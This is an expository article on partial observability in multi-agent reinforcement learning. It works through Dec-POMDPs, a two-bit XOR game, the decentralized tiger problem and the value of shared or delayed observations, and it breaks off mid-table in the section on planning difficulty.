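# Partial observability in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether pooling observations recovers the missing state

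## What each agent sees, and what recovering the state means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. Such environments are usually partially observable, meaning that no agent observes everything relevant to its decision. For example, a robot's camera may cover only one room, and a household's meter records only that household. A common proposal is for the agents to compensate by combining their information. Whether this works depends on distinctions that the phrase "sharing information" blurs, and the field's standard models provide terms for them.

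### States, observations and beliefs

The state s is everything about the environment that, together with the agents' actions, determines the rewards and what happens next. An observation o is the part of the state, possibly noisy, that one agent receives at one step. An agent's history h is the sequence of its past observations and actions. Its policy π is a rule that turns a history into an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The value of a policy, V(π), is the total reward it earns on average; in many models, later rewards count less.

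An agent that observes the state itself can forget the past, because the current state already holds all that matters for the future. Its problem is a Markov decision process. If the agent does not see the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP:

POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀)

Here S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. Ω is the set of possible observations, O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′, and b₀ is the distribution of the first state.

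The agent in a POMDP needs memory, though not of every detail. It can replace its history with a belief b, a probability distribution over states given that history, and revise the belief by Bayes' rule after each step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which an object is in one of two rooms. The agent starts out considering both rooms equally likely, and its sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. One reading of "left" raises the agent's belief that the object is in the left room to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The agent can then discard the readings, because the belief contains all the information they gave about the object's location.

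With several agents that share one reward, the model becomes a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP:

Dec-POMDP = (n, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, b₀)

The transition and the reward depend on the actions of all n agents. O gives the probability of a joint observation (o₁, …, oₙ), of which agent i receives only oᵢ. Each agent acts on its own history hᵢ, and the joint history consists of all the agents' histories. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines this model, which reduces to a POMDP when there is only one agent.

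The belief that a single agent plans with is not available to any agent when there are two or more. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that computing a belief from the joint history requires every agent's actions and observations. No agent has all of these at execution, when the agents act with the policies an algorithm produced during training. An agent can still form a belief about the state from its own history, but it can't plan with that alone, because to predict what happens next, agent 1 must predict what agent 2 will do, and agent 2 will act on a history that agent 1 has never seen.

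Garrido-Merchán's two-rescuer problem shows how much this can matter. Someone needs rescuing from behind one of two equally likely doors. Two rescuers each get their own signal, which indicates the correct door 80% of the time, and each then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could send the pair through the likelier door and average 6.0. If each rescuer follows their own signal, both choose correctly with probability 0.64, both choose wrongly with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. They average 5.36 if the penalty is 2 points, but −0.4 if it is 20. With the larger penalty, they would do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0.

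A planner who saw only one of the two signals would also average 6.0 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), because a second signal can at most tie with the first. Pooling would therefore not help the rescuers choose a better door, but it would give them a signal on which both could act.

### Partial rewards, and the claim under test

Agents may have different reward functions, and they may not observe the rewards they earn. A Dec-POMDP has one reward for the team, while the more general partially observable stochastic game gives each agent its own reward function Rᵢ. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that agents do not observe rewards during execution, since a reward could reveal information about the state that the observations do not. This does not hinder planning, because a planner that knows the model can compute expected rewards in advance. A learning agent has no such model, so it needs reward data.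 In applications it may see only its own reward, or none.

*Federated Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), illustrates both kinds of gap with an electricity microgrid. Each household knows its own battery charge and consumption, and sees its own bill. The power company knows all users' consumption and sees what its diesel generators cost to run. A separate company knows the solar panels' output, and the example mentions no reward for it. Good decisions about the generators and household appliances depend on all of these quantities, but the households and the solar company don't want to share their data.

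Federated learning is a family of methods for training a model jointly without exchanging raw data. Typically each party trains on its own data and sends model parameters to a server, which averages them. Qi and colleagues propose it as a remedy for partial observability. Their introduction describes agents whose partial features, "no matter observations or rewards", are not enough to base decisions on, and adds that federated learning "makes it possible to integrate this information through aggregation". They mainly mean vertical federated reinforcement learning, in which agents in one environment hold different features of its state and combine their model outputs. In the horizontal kind, agents with the same kinds of features, in separate copies of an environment, average their model parameters. Qi and colleagues expect the greatest benefit for agents that receive no reward, whose observations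 would otherwise go unused.

The claim persists in recent surveys. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still defines vertical federation as integrating partial observations, which is done by combining the agents' partial value functions into an approximation of the global one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of methods for mobile networks, recommends vertical federation where different parties hold complementary information about the same network, and allows for unequal access to rewards.

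This is a reasonable goal, but "aggregation" can mean combining observations, value estimates, beliefs or model parameters. Below, "pooling" refers to any of these, though a very small example shows that they don't carry the same information.

### Two bits

At the start of each episode, two fair coin flips set two bits, x₁ and x₂. Agent 1 sees x₁ and agent 2 sees x₂. Agent 1 then answers 0 or 1. It earns a reward of 1 if its answer equals the exclusive-or of the bits, x₁ ⊕ x₂, and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. Agent 2 only observes, so it is what Qi and colleagues call a support-oriented agent.

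Suppose agent 1 must answer without hearing from agent 2. The right answer is x₂ if agent 1 sees x₁ = 0, and 1 − x₂ if it sees x₁ = 1. In both cases, the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If agent 1 answers "1" with probability q, it earns q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 on average, so every policy that takes x₁ as its only input earns 1/2. If agent 2 sends its bit before agent 1 answers, agent 1 can compute the exclusive-or and earn 1 every time.

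Suppose the agents pool everything, but only during training. A server collects both bits, the answers and the rewards from a million episodes and uses them to fit a critic, a learned value estimate that helps train a policy but is not needed at execution. The critic can be perfect, giving the right answer a value of 1 and the wrong answer 0 for every pair of bits. At execution, agent 1's policy still takes only x₁ as input, so it earns 1/2 by the calculation above, which covers every such policy regardless of how it was trained. The recorded values of x₂ don't help, because the next value is independent of them.

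Averaging parameters does not recover the missing state either. Agent 1 could average its network's weights with those of agent 2, or of a thousand agents playing the same game elsewhere, and the resulting network would still be a function of x₁ alone.

Suppose agent 2 also sees the reward, and each agent estimates the value of each answer from its own bit. Both agents estimate 1/2 for both answers, because neither bit alone carries any information about the exclusive-or. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists a simple average, a weighted sum and a neural network as ways to combine partial value estimates. Here the inputs are always 1/2 and 1/2, so even a neural network returns a constant and cannot recover what the pair of bits would have revealed. Exchanging model outputs can work in this game only if training shapes the outputs so that agent 2's bit can be recovered from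 them.

Two variants change the task but not the agents. In the first, the exclusive-or includes a third fair bit, x₃, which neither agent sees. Agent 1 then earns 1/2 on average even if it knows agent 2's bit, because x₃ makes either answer equally likely to be correct. In the second, the reward depends only on x₁, so agent 1 earns 1 on its own and pooling doesn't increase its reward.

| Answer that earns the reward | Agent 1 has its own bit | Pooling in training only, or averaged parameters | Agent 1 has both bits at execution | Agent 1 has the full state |
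|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### When joint observations determine the state

The game with a third bit differs in that the agents' combined observations do not determine the state. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) calls a problem collectively observable when there is a unique world state for each combined observation of the team. It distinguishes this from individual observability, where each agent's own observation determines the state, and from the general case, which makes no assumptions about observability. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) expresses collective observability as a function J that maps every possible pair of observations to the state, J(o₁, o₂) = s. Some authors say "jointly observable" instead, and call a Dec-POMDP with this property a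 Dec-MDP.

Information theory offers an equivalent form that also measures how far a problem falls short. The entropy H(s) is the average uncertainty about the state, in bits, and the conditional entropy H(s | o) is what remains of it once o is known. A problem is collectively observable when

H(s | o₁, …, oₙ) = 0

at every step. In the original game the state holds two bits of uncertainty. Agent 1's observation removes one and agent 2's removes the other. With x₃ in play, one bit remains after both agents have contributed everything.

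A weaker version of the condition replaces the joint observation with the joint history: H(s | h₁, …, hₙ) = 0. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability*, call a state consistent with a history if it has positive probability given that history. The weaker condition therefore requires that only one state be consistent with the joint history. Two cameras that sweep a building may never cover all the rooms at once, so their joint observation fails the original condition. After a full sweep, however, their joint history gives the position of anything that doesn't move.

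Either version is a strong assumption. Oliehoek and colleagues remark that in a general Dec-POMDP, agents who could exchange observations freely and instantly would still not know the true state. The survey by Qi and colleagues avoids this difficulty by defining the vertical setting as one in which the agents' observations together make up the global state. That may be reasonable for the microgrid, but it depends on the environment, and no aggregation method can make it true.

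Pooling can help even when it does not recover the state. The two rescuers' signals do not determine where the victim is. If both signals indicate the left door, the probability that the victim is there is 0.94. On average, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits after one signal and 0.54 bits after both. The team still gains up to 6 points from sharing when splitting up is heavily penalized.

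### Information that would change the decision

An agent also does not always need to know the full state to act optimally. In the variant that rewards x₁ alone, agent 1 plays perfectly without knowing anything about x₂. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, make the general point that hidden features may not affect the rewards or dynamics, or may be redundant given what the agent currently observes. The missing information that matters is the decision-relevant information, meaning the part that would change which action is best.

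Entropy is a poor measure of how much extra information helps. A second signal reduces a planner's uncertainty about the victim by 0.18 bits but doesn't improve its score. Reward is a more useful measure, specifically the best value agents can reach when each acts on its own history, on the joint history, or on the state. More information cannot lower the best achievable value, so each of these three values is at least as high as the one before. (Oliehoek and colleagues prove a corresponding ordering for the value functions that planners use, Q* ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP.) The gap between the first and second values is the most that pooling can add. The gap between the second and third is value that no team with those sensors can gain. In the original two-bit game, the gaps are 1/2 and 0. With the third bit they are 0 and 1/2, and when only x₁ counts both are 0.

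When the acting agent lacks information relevant to its decision, a proposal to pool observations therefore has to pass three tests. The first is that the agents' joint observations must contain the missing information. They do not when the exclusive-or includes x₃, and no protocol can then recover it.

To inform agent 1's answer, x₂ must reach it before it answers. A perfect critic has access to x₂ during training but is not available when agent 1 has to answer. The reward also arrives too late. Agent 1 knows its bit, its answer and whether the answer was right, so it can work out x₂ at the end of every episode, but by then it has already answered.

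An agent that receives complete information on time may still fail to learn to use it. Suppose agent 1 receives both bits, but its policy answers "1" only when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds some threshold. No choice of weights reproduces the exclusive-or. The best choice gets three of the four combinations right and earns 3/4. A larger network can represent the function, but training may not find it.

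Tessera and colleagues' measure of "private information flow" helps with this last test. The flow from agent i to agent j is the amount of information that i's history adds about j's action, beyond what j's own history gives. In the two-bit game, the flow from agent 2 to agent 1 is zero when agent 1 acts on x₁ alone, and one bit when it receives x₂ and answers correctly. The measure depends on what trained agents do, so a value of zero can mean that the information was absent or useless, or that the agents failed to learn. Rescuers who face the 20-point penalty and correctly ignore their signals would also score zero.

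### Memory in place of another agent's view

An agent can sometimes get from its own past observations the information that another agent could have provided. Two readings from one 85% sensor raised the belief that the object was in the left room to 0.97. Two agents, each with one such sensor and independent errors, would reach the same figure by pooling one reading each. The agent with memory reaches it one step later, and only if the object has not moved between readings.

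If the bits in the two-bit game stay fixed for ten rounds and agent 1 sees its reward after each, it can guess in the first round, infer x₂ from the result, and answer correctly in the other nine, for an average total of 9.5. An agent that received x₂ at the outset would earn 10. If the bits are redrawn every round, memory doesn't help, and pooling raises the average reward per round from 1/2 to 1. Wang and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which only one state is consistent with an agent's own history and the agent has no need to communicate.

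This makes experiments harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls an environment "memory improvable" if performance gains in it come from coping with partial observability and not from other factors. Many popular multi-agent benchmarks appear to lack this property. Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios, under matched conditions, and found that only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for high returns. In most of the others, the current observation was presumably enough. The comparison is between trained networks, so some scenarios may reward memory in ways the agents did not learn. Memory is also not always an alternative to another agent's view. In a set of three simple tasks, one of the largest benefits they report for memory came in a task where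 a "listener" must find a goal that only a "speaker" can see, and learns about it through a narrow message channel.

If each agent's current observation is enough to act well, a pooling method that earns high returns has not recovered any missing state. If an agent also needs its own history, but nothing more, the method has to beat agents that have memory but don't pool, because gains over memoryless agents could come from memory alone.

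## The value of sharing observations in the two-agent tiger problem

The decentralized tiger problem has two states, three actions per agent and two possible observations, so one can calculate by hand what a team earns when its members act on their own histories, on the joint history, or on the state. Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted it from a well-known single-agent problem. It is still in use. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026), for example, restates it with the same rewards.

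Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other is treasure, and either arrangement is equally likely. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and their errors are independent. The team receives a single reward:

| What the agents do | Reward |
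|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

When either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again, and whatever the agents hear next is noise. The agents see neither the rewards nor each other's actions. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out in their 2011 paper, they don't even notice when the tiger attacks them. An agent that listens while its partner opens a door can't tell that the door was opened, so it may keep trusting readings from before the reset.

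### Two steps

Suppose the agents act twice. At the first step they have no information about where the tiger is, and opening the same door at random would average −15, so both should listen. Each then has one reading to use in choosing its last action.

Suppose they can't communicate, and each opens the door its own reading favours. Both choose correctly with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both choose wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255. On average the second action earns

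0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 ≈ −12.2

If only one agent opens a door while the other listens, the average reward is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. If both listen again, the reward is −2. The best plan is therefore to listen twice and ignore the readings, for a total of −4. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) report the same optimum in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*. This plan is the best of 729 joint policies. Each agent chooses one of three actions for the first step and one for each of the two possible readings, which gives 3³ = 27 individual policies and 27² = 729 pairs.

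Now let the agents exchange readings before the second action. They open the favoured door together if the readings agree, and listen again if they don't:

−2 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ 10.8

If the agents could see the state, they would open the treasure door at both steps and earn 40. If they exchange readings with a one-step delay, the value falls back to −4, because the partner's reading arrives after the last decision.

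| Information the agents act on | Best value over two steps |
|---|---|
| Own reading | −4 |
| Own reading, with the partner's arriving one step late | −4 |
| Both readings | 10.8 |
| The state | 40 |

Pooling adds 14.8 points if the agents share observations immediately and nothing if they share them a step late. Even with immediate pooling, the value is 29.2 points lower than if the agents could see the state, and no exchange of readings can close this gap. Most of it, 22 points, arises at the first step, when the agents have heard nothing but would already collect treasure if they could see the state. The rest comes from noise, since even two matching readings can both be wrong. The problem is therefore not collectively observable.

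### What the second reading adds

Two readings identify the correct door no more often than one does. They agree 74.5% of the time, and the door they indicate is then about 97% likely to be correct, as in the earlier two-room example. When they disagree, each door is equally likely to be correct. If the agents had to name a door every time, they would be right with probability 0.7225 + 0.255 / 2 = 0.85, the accuracy of a single reading.

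Unlike the two rescuers, these agents can wait, so the second reading is useful to them. Sharing also gives them a common signal, and that benefit can be measured separately by having both agents act on agent 2's reading alone. They then always open the same door, and the second action earns 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, which brings the total to 7.5. The common signal therefore accounts for 11.5 of the 14.8 points gained by sharing.

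Agent 1's reading adds the other 3.3 points. It matters only when it contradicts agent 2's, which happens in 25.5% of cases. The tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, so the pair listens and loses 2 points. Without agent 1's reading, the pair would have opened a door and lost 15 points on average. The reading therefore saves 13 points in each of these cases, which averages to 0.255 × 13 ≈ 3.3 points across all cases.

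Pooling here improves the decision without improving the best guess. A test of methods that reconstruct the state from several agents' observations would therefore give one reading and two readings the same score if it counted only how often the reconstruction was correct. A method that passed on the best guess without its confidence would lose the 3.3 points, because the agents would not know when to wait.

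### Longer horizons

With a third step, agents that can't communicate have a way to use their readings. Each listens twice, and opens a door only if its own two readings agree. An agent then has two correct readings with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225 and a mixed pair with probability 0.255. Combining these for both agents, the third action earns on average

0.5220 × 20 + 0.3685 × 9 − 0.0325 × 100 − 0.0115 × 101 − 0.0650 × 2 − 0.0005 × 50 ≈ 9.19

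After subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening, the total is 5.19, which matches the published optimum. By remembering its own readings, each agent can reach the same 97% confidence that the pair reached after one step by pooling, but the agents still lack a common signal. In about 37% of cases, one agent opens the treasure door while the other, whose readings were mixed, is still listening, and the team gets 9 points instead of a possible 20.

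If the agents can pool their readings, they should also listen twice and then decide on all four readings together. They open the door that the majority favours and listen if the readings split evenly. The majority is right with probability 0.8905 and wrong with probability 0.0120, so the plan earns

−4 + 0.8905 × 20 − 0.0120 × 50 − 0.0975 × 2 ≈ 13.0

Opening a door as soon as the first two readings agree would earn 15.9 over the remaining two steps, slightly less than the 16.5 for listening once more. Pooling now adds 7.8 points, about half as much as it added over two steps, because the extra step helps agents that rely on memory more than it helps agents that share.

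The optimal values without communication are 4.8 for four steps, 7.0 for five and 10.4 for six. The value is lower for four steps than for three because the agents must act at every step, and even listening loses them 2 points. With four steps, the best plan is for each agent to listen three times and open a door only if all three of its readings agree. Oliehoek and colleagues (2011) found that a fast planning method missed this plan. The method undervalued listening because it valued each action as if the state would become visible at the next step. Its agents opened a door after only two matching readings, for a total of 3.19. The same bias appears below with critics that see the state during training.

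Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed exact optima for longer versions of the problem, both without communication and with full sharing of observations. The table combines their values with those derived above. An agent that sees the state earns 20 at every step.

| Steps | No communication | Full, immediate sharing | State visible |
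|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.0 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 60 |
| 8 | 12.2 | 47.7 | 160 |
| 9 | 15.6 | 53.5 | 180 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 60.5 | 200 |

They also solved a middle case, in which agents can communicate only under certain conditions. The value over ten steps is 34.7, so occasional communication provides about 43% of the gain from full sharing. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives 59.817 for the best centralized policy, but this is not comparable with the ten-step values because it is for an unlimited horizon in which later rewards count less.

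Over still longer horizons, computing exact solutions without communication is infeasible, but Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) bound the optimal value in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**. Their best policy for 50 steps earns 81.0, and they prove that no policy can earn more than 101.3. For 100 steps, the figures are 170.9 and 206.4. A pair that shares its readings could earn about 302 in 50 steps by repeating the ten-step plan five times, starting afresh each time. That is roughly three times the upper bound without communication.

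The tiger problem is unusually favourable to sharing because its penalties for acting alone are large. Al-Husseini and colleagues ran the same comparison on other standard problems. In one, two firefighters move along a row of three houses, and each sees unreliable signs of fire only at its own location. Full sharing improves the five-step value from −7.07 to −6.98. In a box-pushing task with two robots, sharing raises it from 107.7 to 109.1. In their medical evacuation scenario, where aircraft and boats must meet to transfer patients, the benefit depends heavily on the horizon. Sharing adds almost nothing over six steps (3.20 against 3.18) but doubles the value over seven (6.62 against 3.27).

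### Why free communication makes planning easier

Sharing observations also changes how hard it is to find a good plan. If messages are free, instant and reliable, agents lose nothing by sending each other every observation, since the recipient can ignore whatever it does not need. Pynadath and Tambe proved that such sharing is optimal in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. Every agent then has the joint history, so it can compute the same belief as the others, work out the team's best joint action and carry out its own part. The team acts as a single decision-maker facing a POMDP, or a Markov decision process if the problem is collectively observable.

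Complexity theory describes how much easier this is. It sorts problems into classes according to how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the length.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time.
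- NEXP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take far longer.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. For planning over a finite horizon, the results are:

| What the agents share | The team's problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All observations, which together determine the state | Markov decision process | In P |
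| All observations, which leave the state uncertain | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |

The last result comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein extended for a journal in 2002. They proved that the problem is NEXP-complete with only two agents, even when the agents' combined observations determine the state. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

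Collective observability does not help here for the same reason as in the two-bit game: without communication, no agent has the combined observations.

The tiger problem also shows why finding the best joint policy is difficult. Over h steps, an agent can have 2ʰ − 1 histories of readings, including the empty one, and its policy must choose one of three actions for each. Two agents therefore have 3 to the power 2(2ʰ − 1) joint policies, which is 729 for two steps, about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four and about 10⁶⁰ for six. Nor can a planner choose actions for one history at a time, because an agent's best response to any reading depends on what its partner would do after each reading the partner might have had.

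Agents that pool their readings avoid this. They only need to track how many more readings have favoured one door than the other since an agent last opened a door, because that difference determines their belief. On the ten-step problem, Al-Husseini and colleagues' method took less than a second with full sharing. The method they used for agents without communication took 271 seconds, up from 6 seconds for nine steps.

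These are worst-case results, and many problems are easier. In their 2014 paper, Oliehoek and colleagues reduced the time to solve the four-step tiger problem optimally from 563 seconds to at most 0.01 seconds on the same computer. One of their two main techniques merges histories that have the same implications for the state and for the partner's history. For instance, an agent that hears "left, right" can draw the same conclusions about both as one that hears "right, left".

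Finding a joint policy guaranteed to be within a fixed distance of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. Faster methods lack this guarantee and can fail even when sharing observations could not help. Nair and colleagues tested a method that improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the other's fixed. In one variant of the tiger problem, they removed the penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. The agents can then ignore their readings and open that door together at both steps, for an average total reward of 20. The method sometimes settled on listening twice, for a total of −4, because an agent that starts opening doors while its partner listens lowers the team's reward. Restarting the search from random policies avoided this failure.

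### The price of a message

Communication usually uses bandwidth, energy or time. Al-Husseini and colleagues describe the standard model of this, introduced by Goldman and Zilberstein, which extends the Dec-POMDP with a set of possible messages and a cost for sending them. At one extreme, communication is free. Oliehoek and colleagues note that an ordinary Dec-POMDP can be read as the other extreme, where messages have infinite cost.

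A message is worth sending if it raises the expected reward by more than the penalty for sending it. In the two-step tiger problem, suppose each reading that one agent sends to the other deducts c points from the reward, and the agents decide in advance which readings to send. If agent 2 sends its reading and both agents act on it, the expected reward before penalties rises from −4 to 7.5, a gain of 11.5 points. If agent 1 also sends its reading, the expected reward rises to 10.8, a further gain of 3.3. The agents should therefore send nothing if c is above 11.5, one reading if c is between 3.3 and 11.5, and both if c is below 3.3.

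The agents can do better if agent 1 waits for agent 2's message and replies only when its own reading disagrees. Agent 2 can then take silence to mean agreement. Agent 1 replies in 25.5% of cases, and each reply saves the team 13 points by stopping it from opening a door at even odds. A reply is worth sending if the penalty per message, c, is below 13, whereas a reading sent every time is worth only 3.3 points. The full exchange uses 1.255 messages on average and is worthwhile if c is below about 11.8. It requires a reliable channel, because agent 2 would mistake a lost reply for agreement.

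The best time to send a message depends on when it could change an action. In the three-step problem, agents that share everything listen at the second step regardless of what they heard at the first, so a message sent between those steps does not change the second action. If one message can carry two readings, the agents can wait until just before the third action to exchange both, and still gain the full 7.8 points that sharing adds with half as many messages.

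Finding the best communication plan is harder in general than these examples suggest. Each agent must use only its own history to decide whether to send a message, so it has to estimate what its partner already knows and how the partner would act without the message. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their general model, which includes penalties for sending messages, is NEXP-complete. In the worst case, planning for a team with these penalties is as hard as planning for a team that can't communicate.

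## Delayed sharing and the difficulty of computing good policies

Agents that share every observation immediately can plan as a single decision-maker, while planning for agents that share nothing is NEXP-complete. Many real systems fall in between because messages arrive late or travel in only one direction. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023), Liu and Zhang work out when an algorithm can find good policies for such systems with manageable computation and data. They model the systems as partially observable stochastic games, so agents may have their own rewards. The paper extends their conference paper *Partially Observable Multi-agent RL with (Quasi-)Efficiency* (2023).

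### Common and private information

Liu and Zhang divide what the agents know at each step into two parts. The common information c is the part of the joint history that every agent knows. Agent i's private information pᵢ is everything else that agent i knows. Its policy takes both as input. A sharing pattern determines what becomes common, and when:

- With full sharing, all observations and actions become common immediately, and no agent has private information.
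- With one-step delayed sharing, everything up to the previous step is common. Each agent's newest observation is private.
- With one-directional sharing, agent 2 receives agent 1's observations immediately, but agent 1 receives agent 2's a step late. Agent 1 has no private information, and agent 2's consists of its newest observation.

Their results also cover two patterns with longer delays. In the first, only one agent's actions affect the state, and in the second, no agent's actions do.

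### A coordinator that knows only what everyone knows

Common information lets the agents act as if a coordinator were directing them. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis develop this idea in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). The imaginary coordinator knows only the common information. It gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps every possible piece of private information to an action, because the right action may depend on something that only that agent knows. The agent then applies the rule to its own private information.

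The agents don't need a real coordinator. All of them know c, so each can work out the prescriptions for the whole team and then follow its own.

In the two-step tiger problem without communication, for example, the agents' only common knowledge is that both have listened. A prescription for the last action specifies what an agent does after hearing the tiger on the left and after hearing it on the right. With three actions and two possible observations, each agent has 3² = 9 prescriptions, which makes 81 pairs. In the best pair, both agents listen again whatever they heard.

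The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Its actions are prescriptions, and its observations are the additions to the common information at each step. It can't see the state or the agents' private information, so its belief covers both, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) explains. Garrido-Merchán attributes the jump in difficulty from POMDPs to Dec-POMDPs to the lack of a belief that all agents share. Here the coordinator's belief can serve as that shared belief, because every agent can compute it.

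The number of prescriptions can again make good policies hard to compute. If the tiger agents share nothing, each could have heard any of 32 sequences of readings after five rounds of listening, so each has 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible prescriptions. With one-step delayed sharing, only the newest reading is private, so each agent has nine possible prescriptions no matter how long the problem lasts. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several other sharing arrangements that researchers have analysed with versions of this approach, including periodic sharing and the sharing of beliefs.

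### What a delay costs the tiger agents

The coordinator makes it easy to calculate how much late or one-way messages are worth in the tiger problem:

| Sharing pattern | Best value over two steps | Best value over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 5.2 |
| One-step delayed | −4.0 | 8.8 |
| One-directional | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| Full | 10.8 | 13.0 |

With a one-step delay and three steps, the agents should listen twice. Before the third action, the first pair of readings is common and the second pair is private. If the first pair agrees, the coordinator tells both agents to open the door it favours, whatever they heard since. If it disagrees, they listen again. The total is

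−4 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ 8.8

The agents ignore their newest readings, even though these are informative. When the first pair of readings agrees, the third action earns 17.9 on average if both agents open the door regardless, but it would earn 15.3 if each agent listened whenever its newest reading contradicted that pair. Acting on private readings can lead the agents to choose different actions, and here the resulting loss outweighs the benefit of the extra information.

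With one-directional sharing, both agents know agent 1's reading before the second action and can act on it together, which gives the 7.5 found earlier for a single common signal. Before the third action they have three readings in common. They open the door that the majority favours, which is correct with probability 0.939:

−4 + 0.939 × 20 − 0.061 × 50 ≈ 11.7

Messages that arrive a step late provide no gain in a two-step problem, but in a three-step problem they provide nearly half of the gain from full sharing. A late observation is still useful if the state has not changed and the agents have a decision left to make.

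### How informative the joint observations are

Whether an algorithm can find such plans efficiently also depends on the observations themselves. Liu and Zhang measure how informative they are with a condition called γ-observability. Take any two beliefs b and b′ about the state. Each belief assigns a probability to every joint observation o. A problem is γ-observable if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs,

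Σₒ |P(o | b) − P(o | b′)| ≥ γ · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

The condition requires that if two beliefs differ, their predictions about the next joint observation differ at least γ times as much. A sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and otherwise reports nothing satisfies it. The largest possible value, γ = 1, corresponds exactly to collective observability. If the largest γ that satisfies the condition is 0, two different beliefs lead to identical predictions.

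In the two-bit game, let b be certain that the bits are (0, 0) and b′ be certain that they are (0, 1). The beliefs differ by 2 in total. Agent 1 sees a 0 in either case, so its predictions are the same and γ = 0 for agent 1 alone. By symmetry, γ = 0 for agent 2 alone. For both agents together, each state gives a different joint observation, so the two sides of the inequality are always equal with γ = 1. Adding a third bit that neither agent sees would make γ = 0 again.

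In the tiger problem, one reading gives γ = 0.7. Let b assign probability 1 to the tiger being on the left, and b′ assign probability 1 to it being on the right. The beliefs again differ by 2, and the predictions differ by |0.85 − 0.15| + |0.15 − 0.85| = 1.4. With two readings, the probability of hearing "left" twice is 0.7225 under b and 0.0225 under b′. The probabilities of hearing "right" twice are the reverse, and a mixed pair is equally likely under both beliefs. The predictions therefore still differ by 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and γ stays at 0.7 for the same reason that a second reading doesn't improve the best guess.

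A value of γ therefore can't indicate how much a team would gain from pooling. In the two-step tiger problem, pooling adds 14.8 points without changing γ. (The figure of 0.7 applies when both agents have just listened. After a door opens, what they hear is noise and γ is 0 for that step, but the reset also makes everything they heard earlier irrelevant.)

The condition also excludes some problems in which the joint history reveals the state. For example, the two cameras that sweep a building have γ = 0, because at any one step their observations are the same whichever uncovered room an object is in. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) concerns single-agent problems of this kind, in which recent history determines the state.

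### Why neither condition is enough alone

Liu and Zhang's main results for planning are:

| What the agents share | Joint observations | What the algorithm must find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
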